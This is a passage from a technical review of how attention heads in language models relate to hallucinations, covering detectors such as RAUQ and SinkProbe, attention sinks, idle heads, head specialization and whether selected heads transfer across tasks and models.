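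A fetching head can also attend to the right word and extract the wrong fact. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "subject heads", which attend to the subject and extract facts about it even when the question asks for something else. For a question about an athlete's sport, such a head might promote the athlete's country. The model normally reaches the right answer because several heads and other components add to that answer's score. An error could arise when their combined contributions give a wrong answer the highest total score, even though every head's attention looks normal.

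### Attention to the words that constrain an answer

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) studied both right and wrong answers. They treated a question as a set of constraints. In a request for Kobe Bryant's birth year, the name is the constraint, while a request for a film might name both a director and an award. They measured how strongly the heads draw on the constraint words just before the answer begins, using more than 40,000 prompts and Llama-2 models of three sizes.

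The models were wrong more often when they drew less on these words. SAT Probe, a linear probe on the attention weights, predicted errors almost as well as the model's own confidence. Combining the two usually worked best, so each contains some information that the other lacks. In some errors, the model was confident but gave almost no attention to the constraint.

The heads may be responding to how familiar a name is. The attention weights also predicted the popularity of the basketball players in the questions, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, and models make more mistakes about obscure players. The errors seem to start early. In the 7B and 13B models, weights from an intermediate layer usually predicted errors as well as weights from the whole model, and stopping there halved the computing time on failed questions. By that layer, something has already gone wrong or is missing,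 and later heads could simply pass on the effects.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't change the attention weights to see whether the answers improved, and they suggest this for future work.

### How an unfamiliar name changes attention

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a mechanism by which missing knowledge changes attention. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each direction, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognizable property.

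The team asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only at the last token of known names, and others almost only at the last token of unknown names. One of the features for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan".

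These features affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream of the 2B chat model, it refused to answer almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction made it refuse less often, though this effect was weaker. For example, the model normally refused to answer a question about "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they added this direction.

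In the next experiment, heads that fetch facts (head 5 of layer 18 and head 3 of layer 20) attended more to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of a known name, attention to that name fell. Adding the known-entity direction raised it. The added direction probably acts by changing the name's key, the vector that later heads compare with their queries. A head that is working normally can therefore produce an unusual attention pattern because an earlier layer has changed its input.

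This experiment also shows why restoring attention may not correct an error. The known-entity direction raised attention to the name, but it also led the chat model to invent facts. If the model never learned when Wilson Brown was born, a head cannot retrieve his birth date by attending more to his name. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that low attention can accompany errors across ordinary questions, but raising attention makes errors more likely on some of those questions.

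The steering results have three limits. First, the researchers added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, so the normal effect of these features may be smaller, though a comparison with random directions makes general disruption a less likely explanation. Second, they didn't hold attention fixed while adding the features, so the refusals could come from other changes that the added vectors caused in later layers. Third, they measured attention from the end of the prompt to a name, not from one answer token to the token before it, so whether a similar route lowers previous-token attention is still unknown.

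### Signals from the question and from the answer

Errors may also show up in a model's hidden states in more than one way. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations from the hidden states of 12 models. They then blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe used. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's classification and answer-anchored if it didn't.

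The researchers sorted the cases by whether blocking changed the verdict, so we would expect blocking to affect one group more. Their other tests are more informative. Replacing the question's key words with those from another question changed the verdict much more often in question-anchored cases. Giving the model only its own answer, without the question, left the verdicts on answer-anchored cases largely unchanged. The answer's text alone must therefore contain some information about errors.

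Question-anchored cases were correct more often than answer-anchored cases and tended to involve better-known subjects. This would make it hard to detect every error from a single attention pattern, since a head that attends to the question might be useful for a famous person but nearly useless for an obscure one.

RAUQ measures attention within the answer, so its signal could be answer-anchored. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the question and checking whether the drop at the false word remains. Luo and colleagues averaged over heads or blocked whole layers, so their results don't identify which heads carry either signal. They also tested only how the probe classified a finished answer, so blocking attention showed what the probe depends on but not why the model made the mistake.

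### What happens when researchers change selected heads

A more direct way to find heads is to intervene on them. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* with Pythia-410M, a small open model with 384 heads. They gave it long strings of the letters A, B and C and measured how the numbers of Bs and Cs changed its preference between two words. Neither word was correct, so they studied only how the input affected the model's choice.

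They first set the heads' outputs to zero and checked whether the effect of the letter counts disappeared. Zeroing between 1 and 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order of the letters. But zeroing a head can disrupt a model without showing what the head contributes, so they also replaced the outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite counts and checked whether the model's preference moved accordingly.

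The researchers then gave the model 16 short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and asked which state had more support. The model's accuracy was 77.2%. Zeroing eight heads they had selected using only letter prompts lowered it by 8.2 percentage points, while zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. Zeroing eight heads selected on prompts with reports lowered it by 15.2 points. So a few heads have a large effect on this task, but they may help either to weigh the reports or to write "yes" or "no". The evidence was also in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what causes false statements from memory.

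Another of their tests separated where a head attends from what it copies. For three of the four letter orders, replacing only what representative heads copied reproduced most of the effect, scoring 0.85 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Replacing only their attention patterns scored 0.12 to 0.35. Researchers who record only attention weights could easily miss how these heads influence an answer.

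*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, changed attention weights during ordinary text generation. When a detector flagged a likely hallucination, the method raised selected heads' attention to the supplied text. The share of hallucinated outputs fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across four models. This suggests that too little attention to the source contributes to some errors, or at least that more attention can prevent them.

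This result is weaker evidence that a few heads are special. By default, the method selects 16 heads in each layer of the upper half of the model, which in Llama-2 7B is 256 heads, a quarter of the total. The reported reductions are relative to the unmodified model, so they don't show whether giving random heads the same boost would have worked as well. That comparison matters because Wang and Veitch found that random heads could often steer a model as well as selected ones.

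### A direct test of uncertainty-aware heads

Vazhentsev and colleagues found that previous-token attention in uncertainty-aware heads correlates with errors, and that a detector can use it to predict them. Their experiments don't show whether this attention also causes errors, because the researchers changed only which heads the detector used and how it combined their weights, and left the model's own heads unchanged. A drop in this attention could therefore be a cause of the error or a consequence of it.

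A direct test would change the head's attention while the model chooses a word. Suppose a head normally gives the previous token a weight of 0.6, but only 0.1 just before the model writes "falcon". Researchers would restore the weight to 0.6, scale the other weights to add up to 0.4, and see whether the model now writes "gloves". They would then lower the weight to 0.1 where the model usually answers correctly, and count the new errors. They would repeat both steps on random heads from the same layers, changing those heads' outputs by a similar amount.

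| Restoring attention | Lowering attention | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors | Creates errors | The drop contributes to errors |
| Corrects few errors | Creates errors | Correct answers need the head, but most errors start elsewhere |
| Corrects errors | Creates few errors | The head can help the model recover, but other parts usually make up for its loss |
| Changes little | Changes little | The drop is a result of the error or of the model's uncertainty |

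If random heads gave the same results as the selected ones, none of these explanations would be specific to uncertainty-aware heads. The test would also need to cover many questions, since changing a word in an answer doesn't always improve it. It should include zeroing or replacing the head's output as well as changing its attention weights.

None of the studies described here reports this test. One of the closest, *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025), studies models that give a correct answer and then express doubt about it when asked a follow-up question. The researchers looked for heads whose attention to the answer was associated with this doubt, then masked those heads to check whether the doubt persisted. This is the right kind of experiment, but they selected heads by a different measure and studied a different behaviour, so it can't settle whether a drop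 in previous-token attention leads a model to write something false.

### Does a hallucinating model fall back on general expectations?

Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift from the immediate context to general expectations, which they call "global priors". They offer this as the reasoning behind RAUQ but don't test it separately.

A head can't attend to the model's learned expectations, because those are in the model's parameters and attention can only go to tokens in the text. The explanation could still work indirectly. If the head moved its attention to the first token and copied little of use from it, feed-forward networks and other heads would have more influence on the next word. Wu and colleagues observed this shift in retrieval heads, but nobody has shown that it happens in uncertainty-aware heads.

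It's also unclear why paying less attention to the previous token would make a statement false. In an answer about King Henry's portrait, the previous token may be a word like "a", which helps with grammar but contains no evidence about what he is holding. That evidence is in the question or in what the model has learned about the painting. Correct answers from memory also depend on learned expectations, so this dependence alone doesn't explain why attention to the previous token drops only when the answer is wrong.

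RAUQ's mistakes are also some evidence against this account. Most of the false answers it rated as safe were common misbeliefs. A model probably does follow what people usually write in these cases, so if the account is right, attention should drop sharply and the uncertainty score should be high. The evidence isn't decisive, because RAUQ also uses token probabilities, and high probabilities may have kept the score low even though attention dropped. Plotting the heads' attention for the misbeliefs alone would show whether it dropped.

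Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried comparing each head's attention weight with its earlier weights. They subtracted the average of the previous five weights, or subtracted or divided by the average of all earlier weights. These versions improved results on some datasets but not on average. They should have worked better if a sudden drop in attention to the local context were the main sign of error, so the signal may come partly from attention that is low throughout an answer. Such low attention could reflect the answer's style or topic as well as the model's uncertainty.

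A better test would measure what the heads contribute to the next word. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used prompts that state a different capital from the one the model has memorized, and measured whether each head promotes the capital in the prompt or the memorized one. Researchers could apply this method to uncertainty-aware heads and compare correct answers from the prompt, correct answers from memory and wrong answers from memory. If previous-token attention is low whenever the model answers from memory, the drop reflects the answer's source rather than its accuracy. If it is low only for wrong answers and for correct answers with high uncertainty, uncertainty is the better explanation.

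## Why do most heads show no clear pattern?

A head may show no reaction to an error because it gives the previous token too little attention, because it is idle, because its function is unrelated to the error, or because training has made its attention nearly constant. These explanations are mostly compatible, and each probably accounts for some heads. They are more useful for ruling heads out than for predicting which of the others will react.

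### Little room to fall

A drop from 0.6 to 0.1 in previous-token attention is easy to see in a plot, but a head that starts at 0.02 can lose at most 0.02.

Yet both heads may have reacted equally strongly, so it is fairer to compare how far the previous token's score fell. If a is the attention on the previous token and only that token's score changes, lowering the score by s divides the odds, a/(1 − a), by eˢ. A drop in attention from 0.6 to 0.1 takes the odds from 1.5 to 0.11, which corresponds to a fall of 2.6 in the score. The table shows how the same fall in score affects heads with other starting weights.

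| Normal weight | Weight after the fall | Absolute fall | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 83% |
| 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.18 | 91% |
| 0.02 | 0.0015 | 0.018 | 92% |

The head that starts at 0.60 loses 27 times as much weight as the one that starts at 0.02, although their scores fall by the same amount. Percentage changes better reflect the fall in score for heads with low weights, but they understate it for a head that starts near 1.

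When a head's score for a token changes slightly, its attention weight a on that token changes by about a(1 − a) times as much. This factor is 0.24 when a is 0.6, but only 0.02 when a is 0.02. So even if an error lowered the previous token's score by the same amount in all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B, a plot of their weights would show a clear drop only in the few heads that normally give that token much attention. Uncertainty-aware heads therefore look rare partly because they are identified by changes in weight.

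It is harder to say how large a part this plays. When Vazhentsev and colleagues divided each attention weight by the head's earlier average, RAUQ's mean PRR fell from 0.413 to 0.289. But they tried this only on the heads RAUQ had already selected, so the result doesn't show whether heads with low weights react. This division also erases any difference between an answer where a head's attention is low throughout and one where it is high throughout.

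Shelmanov and colleagues' correlations are better evidence because they don't depend on scale. Dividing all of a head's weights by 100 would leave its correlation unchanged. Most heads still had a negligible correlation with false claims. Labelling whole claims as false probably weakened the correlations, but weights that were already too small to fall much are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

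One direct test is to calculate an AUROC for each head from its weights at correct and incorrect tokens. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so a head that drops from 0.02 to 0.0015 can score as well as one that drops from 0.6 to 0.1. If heads with low weights scored about as well as the selected ones, their apparent lack of reaction would be a result of how reaction was measured. This explanation would fail for most of the low-weight heads if most of them scored near 0.5.

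### Why softmax leads to idle heads

Many heads give the previous token little weight because nearly all their weight goes to an attention sink, usually the first token. This happens partly because softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight.

Suppose none of three tokens is relevant to a head, and each gets a score of −5. Softmax still gives each a weight of 0.33, so the head copies a mixture of three irrelevant value vectors. The model can avoid this by learning to give the first token a high score and a value vector close to zero. If the head then puts 0.97 of its attention on that token, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

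Changing softmax can remove the need for a sink. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, describe a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to softmax's denominator. With a constant of 1, the three irrelevant tokens would get weights of about 0.007 each, so the head could be idle while giving almost no attention to any of them.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a simple task in which the model has to act only when a trigger token appears. It proves that any single-layer softmax model that makes almost no errors on this task must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token wherever there is no trigger. A model with ReLU attention, which doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, can solve the task perfectly without a sink. The proof shows why a sink is useful, but not how many heads in a large language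 model use one for this purpose.

Head size also affects the strength of sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that sinks became steadily stronger as the length of each head's vectors increased from 8 to 128 numbers (Llama-3.1 8B uses 128). The paper suggests that larger heads have more space to separate the sink's key from all the others.

### How many heads are idle?

A head with a strong sink may still affect the model's output, because its effect also depends on the values it copies. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared 12 ways to identify idle heads, based on attention weights, values or outputs. They tested each measure by zeroing the outputs of the heads it classified as idle for each input. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy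 on the MMLU exam questions within 1% of the original.

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output vector relative to those of other heads in its layer. It was among the best three measures for 13 of the 14 models. A search only for heads that attend to the first token missed more than half of the heads the models did not need.

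In Llama-3.1 8B, 17% of the heads is about 175 out of 1,024, which is too few. The true number of idle heads may be higher, since the researchers required the model to do without all the chosen heads at once, but it would have to be more than half to explain why most heads show no pattern.

Whether a head is idle also depends on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B, which is active on computer code but dormant on Wikipedia articles. When the researchers silenced it, the model became much worse at predicting code. Someone who studied this head only on Wikipedia articles could easily dismiss it as useless.

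Sok and colleagues studied the heads with the strongest sinks in three models, including Llama-3.1 8B. Removing any one of these heads barely changed accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head with a weaker sink had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, most noticeably in Gemma-3 4B, which has only 272 heads. The strongest sinks were mostly in the later layers. The researchers think the model has already formed an interpretation of the text by then, so additional heads contribute less.

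Removing many of these heads together harmed performance. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1 8B by 25%, its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and on MMLU alone from 65.3% to 52.4%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6, meaning it predicted the text less well. At least some of the removed heads must have been useful or been backups for one another.

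*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of multimodal models, found no consistent link between the strength of a head's sink and the effect of removing the head. Removing heads with similarly strong sinks sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. This is another reason to measure a head's output before calling it idle.

Researchers could test whether idleness explains the missing patterns by recording each head's output length on the same correct and incorrect answers they use to look for drops. If it does, the heads without a pattern should have short outputs. Idleness would not explain a head that has a long output and still doesn't react, and the low counts of idle heads suggest there are many such heads.

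### A head that looks idle may still help detect errors

Sinks themselves help predict hallucination. SinkProbe, a sink-based detector by Binkowski and colleagues, reached AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.896 across four models and seven datasets. It beat six other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, usually by less than 2%.

The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, often the marker that opens the text. This sink alone gave a strong signal. Weaker sinks were more often in the answer, and including them improved detection, particularly when the number per head rose from two to five.

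A sink can carry information because its weight depends on how much attention the other tokens receive. If the weight on the first token falls from 0.97 to 0.90, the total for all other tokens more than triples, from 0.03 to 0.10. A plot of previous-token attention might show almost no change, but a probe could still use the difference. SinkProbe and RAUQ may be detecting the same event in some heads, if attention shifts from the previous token to a sink.

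Binkowski and colleagues report that SinkProbe relies mainly on sinks with long value vectors. These sinks affect the head's output, so the signal need not come from idle heads. Their evidence comes from two datasets, where the layers with the largest probe weights were often those where the lengths of the output vectors differed most between hallucinated and correct answers. The match was imperfect, and they compared layers, not individual heads.

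Researchers could test whether idle heads, whose outputs are near zero, carry information about errors by training one version of SinkProbe only on those heads and another on the rest. An AUROC near 0.5 for the idle heads would mean that they carry little such information. If the AUROC were high, these heads could indicate an error but could hardly cause it, since they contribute almost nothing to the text.

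### How heads come to differ

Most heads are active, but they may show no clear pattern because an error doesn't affect what they do. For example, a head that links verbs to their subjects probably behaves much the same when the model gets a date wrong.

The heads in a layer have the same design and start with random parameters, so none starts with such a job. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies how heads diverge in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its single attention layer must find the one token in a sequence that contains a hidden pattern, while all the others are random noise. In one version of the task, part of the pattern stays the same across sequences and part switches between positive and negative.

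At first, all the heads learned the constant part. In a simulation with two heads and vectors of 10,000 numbers, they began learning it at about time 1 in the researchers' units. At about time 10, they split, and one began to match the positive version of the changing part while the other began to match the negative version.

The delay occurs because training updates two identical heads in the same way, so only random differences in their starting parameters or in the updates can separate them. These differences start tiny but grow exponentially. With vectors of D numbers, a head's initial match to the hidden pattern is about 1/√D, which is 0.01 when D is 10,000. Reaching about 1 requires 100-fold growth, which takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 times as long as growing by a factor of *e*. With vectors of a million numbers, the match would have to grow 1,000-fold, which takes 6.9 times as long as growing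 by a factor of *e*.

Which head does which job therefore depends partly on chance. The theory predicts that heads will divide the work, but not that head 25 rather than head 24 will become sensitive to errors.

The theory does predict that heads learn strong patterns before weaker ones. Sagitova and colleagues compare this prediction with studies by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, who examined copies of language models saved at successive points in training (checkpoints). Those models learned which words tend to follow each other before they learned longer sequences and induction.

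The amount of training data matters as well as the training time. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained the model BERT-Small to fill in missing words, using datasets of different sizes. They checked how often the best head's strongest attention linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically. This ability emerged sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes rather than improving steadily with more data.

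Heads in the mathematical model can also diverge without learning anything useful. When the penalty on large parameters was weak, the heads fitted accidental features of the training data, and their differences didn't help on new data. So two heads with distinct attention patterns don't necessarily have distinct functions, and some of the variety researchers see between heads may mean very little.

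### What pruning shows about specialized heads

Researchers found signs of a division of labour among attention heads before today's large language models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from a translation model. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads that attend within the source sentence, and in 4 of those 8 cases quality improved. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, Voita and colleagues also found in 2019 that translation models could lose heads with little damage.

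Removing one head at a time would give the same result whether a few specialized heads perform most of the computation or many heads perform the same function. The first explanation is the usual one. It predicts that most heads won't respond to errors, while the second predicts that many heads will respond together. Guo and colleagues found high correlations between heads in the same layer, which suggests that many heads share the function.

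Heads in the same model may specialize in some functions and duplicate each other in the rest. But none of these studies of specialization measured how heads respond to false statements, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

A stronger test would be to train the same small language model from several random initializations and find the heads that respond to errors in each run. If division of labour explains why only a few heads respond, these heads should vary in position but have similar functions. If they are previous-token heads, for example, they should respond to errors only after they have learned to attend to the previous token. Division of labour would be a poor explanation if the heads had nothing in common or responded before they had specialized.

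### Attention that training has settled

Ostmeier and colleagues propose that training gradually settles the attention patterns a model needs for correct answers. They derive HeadEntropy's measure, 1 − Σp², from how easily a head's attention can change.

For each pair of tokens, the softmax Jacobian contains the rate at which token i's weight, pᵢ, changes with token j's score. If i and j are the same token, the rate is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the factor that also determines how much room a weight has to fall. If they are different tokens, the rate is −pᵢpⱼ, because a weight can rise only if others fall. Adding up the rates for each token's own score gives the Jacobian's trace:

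Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The last step holds because the weights sum to 1. The table compares a head with sharp attention to one with flat attention over four tokens.

| | Sharp | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Σp² | 0.941 | 0.250 |
| Trace, 1 − Σp² | 0.059 | 0.750 |
| First weight after its score rises by 0.1 | 0.973 | 0.269 |

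The same change in score moves the flat head's first weight by 0.019 and the sharp head's by only 0.003. So if training changed both heads' scores equally, it would alter the flat head's attention more. Ostmeier and colleagues infer that training hasn't settled diffuse patterns, and that an answer based on them is less likely to reflect what the model has learned.

They illustrate this with a parent who asks whether a feverish child weighing 24 kg can take aspirin. The model calculates a dose correctly from the child's weight but fails to apply the warning that feverish children should avoid aspirin. They argue that training has settled the attention needed to calculate a dose, while the attention that would connect the weight of 24 kg with the warning is still diffuse.

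### A test on five checkpoints

To test this idea, Ostmeier and colleagues used five checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 1,000 TriviaQA questions with the correct answers and recorded the probability of each correct answer and the trace for every head.

Between each pair of successive checkpoints, they ranked questions by how much probability their answers had gained. They labeled the top 10% "learned" and the bottom 10% "unlearned", and used the middle 80% as the control group. On learned questions, the trace fell below that of the control group in all four intervals, with a pooled change of −0.0035. A change this consistent is very unlikely to be chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²). On unlearned questions, the trace stayed close to that of the control group.

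The change is in the predicted direction but tiny. For a head that divides its attention between two tokens, shifting the weights from 0.600 and 0.400 to about 0.609 and 0.391 would lower the trace by the same amount. The figure is also an average over heads. Every head might have changed by 0.0035, or 1% of them might have changed by 0.35 and the rest not at all. The second case would support the idea that only a few heads matter, while the first would count against it.

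The test also leaves the role of training uncertain. The trace measures how far a head's attention weights would move for a given change in its scores, but the actual change in scores depends on the gradient that reaches the head. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this gradient. Researchers could train the model for one step on a question and record how far each head's attention weights move. If heads with low traces moved as much as those with high traces, the trace would be a poor measure of whether attention has settled.

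Settled attention may not mean a correct answer, either. If the training data repeats a popular misconception, attention could settle as firmly for the misconception as for a fact. The theory would then predict low traces for common misbeliefs and high traces for guesses about obscure facts. The checkpoint test used only correct answers, so it can't show whether this happens.

The theory predicts that a head should have a lower trace on a question the model has learned than on one it hasn't. This compares inputs rather than heads, so it doesn't directly explain why one head reacts and its neighbour doesn't. Explaining that requires a further assumption, such as that some heads have settled on every question or on none of them. Their traces would then hardly vary between correct and incorrect answers, while heads that have settled on only some questions would show a difference.

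### How the explanations fit together

Three of the explanations can apply to the same head. Training gives the head a specific function. When the text contains nothing relevant to that function, the head attends to a sink, which leaves little attention for the previous token to lose. The trigger task is an example of the first two steps. A head with 0.97 of its attention on the first token can give the previous token at most 0.03, so being idle is one reason a head's attention to the previous token cannot fall much.

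The explanation that attention has settled is harder to combine with the explanation that heads are idle, because a low trace can fit either one. The sharp head in the table has a trace of 0.059 whether the token it attends to most is a name in the question or a meaningless sink. Ostmeier and colleagues would interpret the low trace as a sign that training has settled an association, but if the token is a sink, the head may just be idle. Measuring output lengths alongside the trace would help tell these cases apart.

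Heads that are idle or give the previous token little weight are unlikely to show a visible drop, and researchers can identify them without labelled answers. This doesn't show which of the other heads will react. A head that gives the previous token an average weight of 0.6 has plenty of room for a drop, but the weight may stay at 0.6 whether the answer is right or wrong.

Ostmeier and colleagues come closest to predicting in advance which heads will be informative. In OLMo-2 1B, they found that the heads with the most diffuse attention during training contributed most to a probe that predicts correct answers. The result covers one model and one dataset, and a head's contribution to a probe depends on which other heads the probe can use.

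This rule also favours different heads from the ones RAUQ selects. A head that gives the previous token a weight of 0.6 can't have a trace above 0.64, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens has a trace of 0.95. Each rule could be right for its own measure, RAUQ's for previous-token attention and the trace for entropy. To test this, researchers could rank all the heads by each rule on unlabelled text, then check on new labelled answers whether previous-token attention reacts most in the heads RAUQ favours and entropy reacts most in the heads that spread their attention most evenly.

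## Are the same heads useful on other tasks and in other models?

In Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ chooses mostly the same heads for translation as for questions about a text, but they help it much more on translation. Trained detectors favour different heads on different datasets, and a change in attention that accompanies errors on one dataset can accompany correct answers on another. Head numbers don't correspond at all between separately trained models. The best evidence that heads keep their behaviour comes from model lineages, each made up of a base model and the models fine-tuned from it.

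### The heads RAUQ chooses for two tasks

Vazhentsev and colleagues counted how often RAUQ selected each head of Llama-3.1 8B on WMT14, a translation dataset, and on CoQA. The table shows the head RAUQ selected most often in seven of the 13 layers it uses.

| Layer | WMT14 | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Head 10 (87.5%) | Head 0 (95.2%) |
| 13 | Head 28 (100%) | Head 28 (100%) |
| 14 | Head 19 (84.2%) | Head 16 (27.0%) |
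| 16 | Head 30 (99.7%) | Head 30 (91.3%) |
| 18 | Head 29 (46.2%) | Head 29 (54.6%) |
| 20 | Head 3 (99.7%) | Head 3 (66.0%) |
| 22 | Head 9 (99.3%) | Head 9 (64.2%) |

The same head was chosen most often on both datasets in 11 of the 13 layers. The exceptions were layer 10, where the top choice switched from head 10 to head 0, and layer 14, where no head dominated on CoQA and the three most common choices together covered only 71% of answers. The top head accounted for more than 90% of answers in only 13 of the 26 combinations of layer and dataset, although the researchers write that it did so in most cases.

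The counts show that RAUQ's rule consistently chooses the same heads, but not that those heads' attention changes when an answer is wrong. A head that attends equally to the previous token in correct and incorrect answers could also be chosen 100% of the time, as head 28 of layer 13 is.

RAUQ's results vary more across tasks than the heads it selects. On Llama-3.1 8B, its PRR was 0.050 higher than perplexity's on WMT14, but only 0.006 higher on CoQA. The best layer also depended on the task. On WMT14, layer 22 alone gave a PRR of 0.412 and layer 30 alone gave 0.272, while on CoQA they gave 0.267 and 0.268. Every set of layers the researchers tried on CoQA scored within 0.010 of the others, so attention may add little there whichever heads RAUQ uses.

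Trained detectors can do much worse on a new dataset than their average scores suggest. On German-to-English translation, the PRR of Lookback Lens fell from 0.613 to −0.018 when its training data contained only questions and summaries. Scores can also drop when the task is familiar. The PRR of TAD fell from 0.444 to −0.101 on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, even though its training data still included two other sets of summaries.

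### Different datasets, different selected heads

Van Dijk recorded which heads an L1 probe selected on four datasets, using ten random seeds for each. The published list contains 71 heads from three models. Only nine appear for more than one dataset, and none appears for all four. The most widely selected is head 2 of layer 31 in Mistral 7B, which the probe selected on GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts).

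This small overlap probably understates how much the datasets share. If many heads carry nearly the same signal, as van Dijk's removal test suggests, an L1 probe may select one of them on TriviaQA and another on HotpotQA. The list also seems to leave out heads that the probe selected only occasionally, since every head listed for Llama-3.2 3B was selected with at least six seeds.

The answer format also differed between datasets. On TruthfulQA the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, while on GSM8K they could write up to 256 tokens. Averaging a head's attention over one letter may measure something quite different from averaging it over many tokens of arithmetic.

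A more direct test, which van Dijk leaves for future work, would train the probe on one dataset and measure its AUROC on another. If the AUROC stayed high, the selected heads would be useful on both datasets, even if the two lists shared no heads. Ostmeier and colleagues ran a similar test with their own measure of attention and found that learned head weights added almost nothing on a new dataset.

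### A signal that reverses

The same head can react to errors in opposite directions on two datasets. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* studies models that process images, and measures the share of each head's attention that goes to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own text. It compares two tasks based on the same 500 photographs. In one, the model describes each picture, and a hallucination is any object it mentions that isn't in the picture. In the other, the researchers use 9,000 questions about whether an object is present, and give the model each question with both "yes" and "no" as the answer.

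The link between hallucination and attention to the image reversed between these tasks. Even within one task, some heads attended more to the image during a hallucination and others less. A reversal can make a detector with a fixed rule worse than guessing. For example, if using low attention to the image to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.70 on one task and the link reversed with equal strength on the other, the same rule would score 0.30 there.

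The reversal may occur because the two tasks count different things as errors. In a description, a hallucinated word always names something missing from the picture, but in the yes-or-no task, a wrong "no" about an object that is present also counts as a hallucination, and the model may attend strongly to that object. The errors would be more alike if the comparison included only wrong "yes" answers from the yes-or-no task.

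Within a single task, the same heads stand out on new examples. The researchers ranked heads by how much their attention changed during hallucinations in one half of the data. In the other half, the top 10% from that ranking accounted for 21% to 33% of the total squared change, compared with 10% to 12% by chance. Most of the change was still spread over the other 90% of heads. The paper's detector has an average AUROC of 0.932, but its training and test images come from the same benchmark, so this figure doesn't show that the learned pattern works on other tasks.

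### Errors of knowledge and errors against a source

Hajji and colleagues tested whether the same detectors work for both kinds of hallucination. For errors of knowledge, they used questions based on Wikipedia and questions about things that don't exist. For errors against a source, they used passages that contradict known facts, contradict themselves or don't contain the answer.

Semantic Entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, did best on errors of knowledge but poorly on errors against a source. A model that misreads a passage may give the same wrong answer every time. For errors against a source, the best methods were versions of RAUQ that average a head's attention over all prompt tokens or all earlier tokens. These are the AUROCs of Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct on the passages that contradict themselves:

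| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic Entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
| RAUQ, selected heads | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, mean of all heads | 0.696 |
| RAUQ with attention to the prompt, selected heads | 0.722 |
| RAUQ with attention to the prompt, mean of all heads | 0.703 |

Selecting heads helped slightly on these passages, but averaging all heads usually did slightly better on the combined datasets. Whether selecting heads helps therefore also depends on the data.

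The large lead over perplexity may have little to do with attention, however. A head's average weight on *m* prompt tokens can't be more than 1/*m*, which is 0.005 for a 200-token prompt. With weights this small, the attention term in RAUQ's formula almost disappears, and each token's confidence after the first is roughly α times its probability. For an answer of N tokens, the uncertainty is then approximately

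average negative log probability + (1 − 1/N) × ln(1/α)

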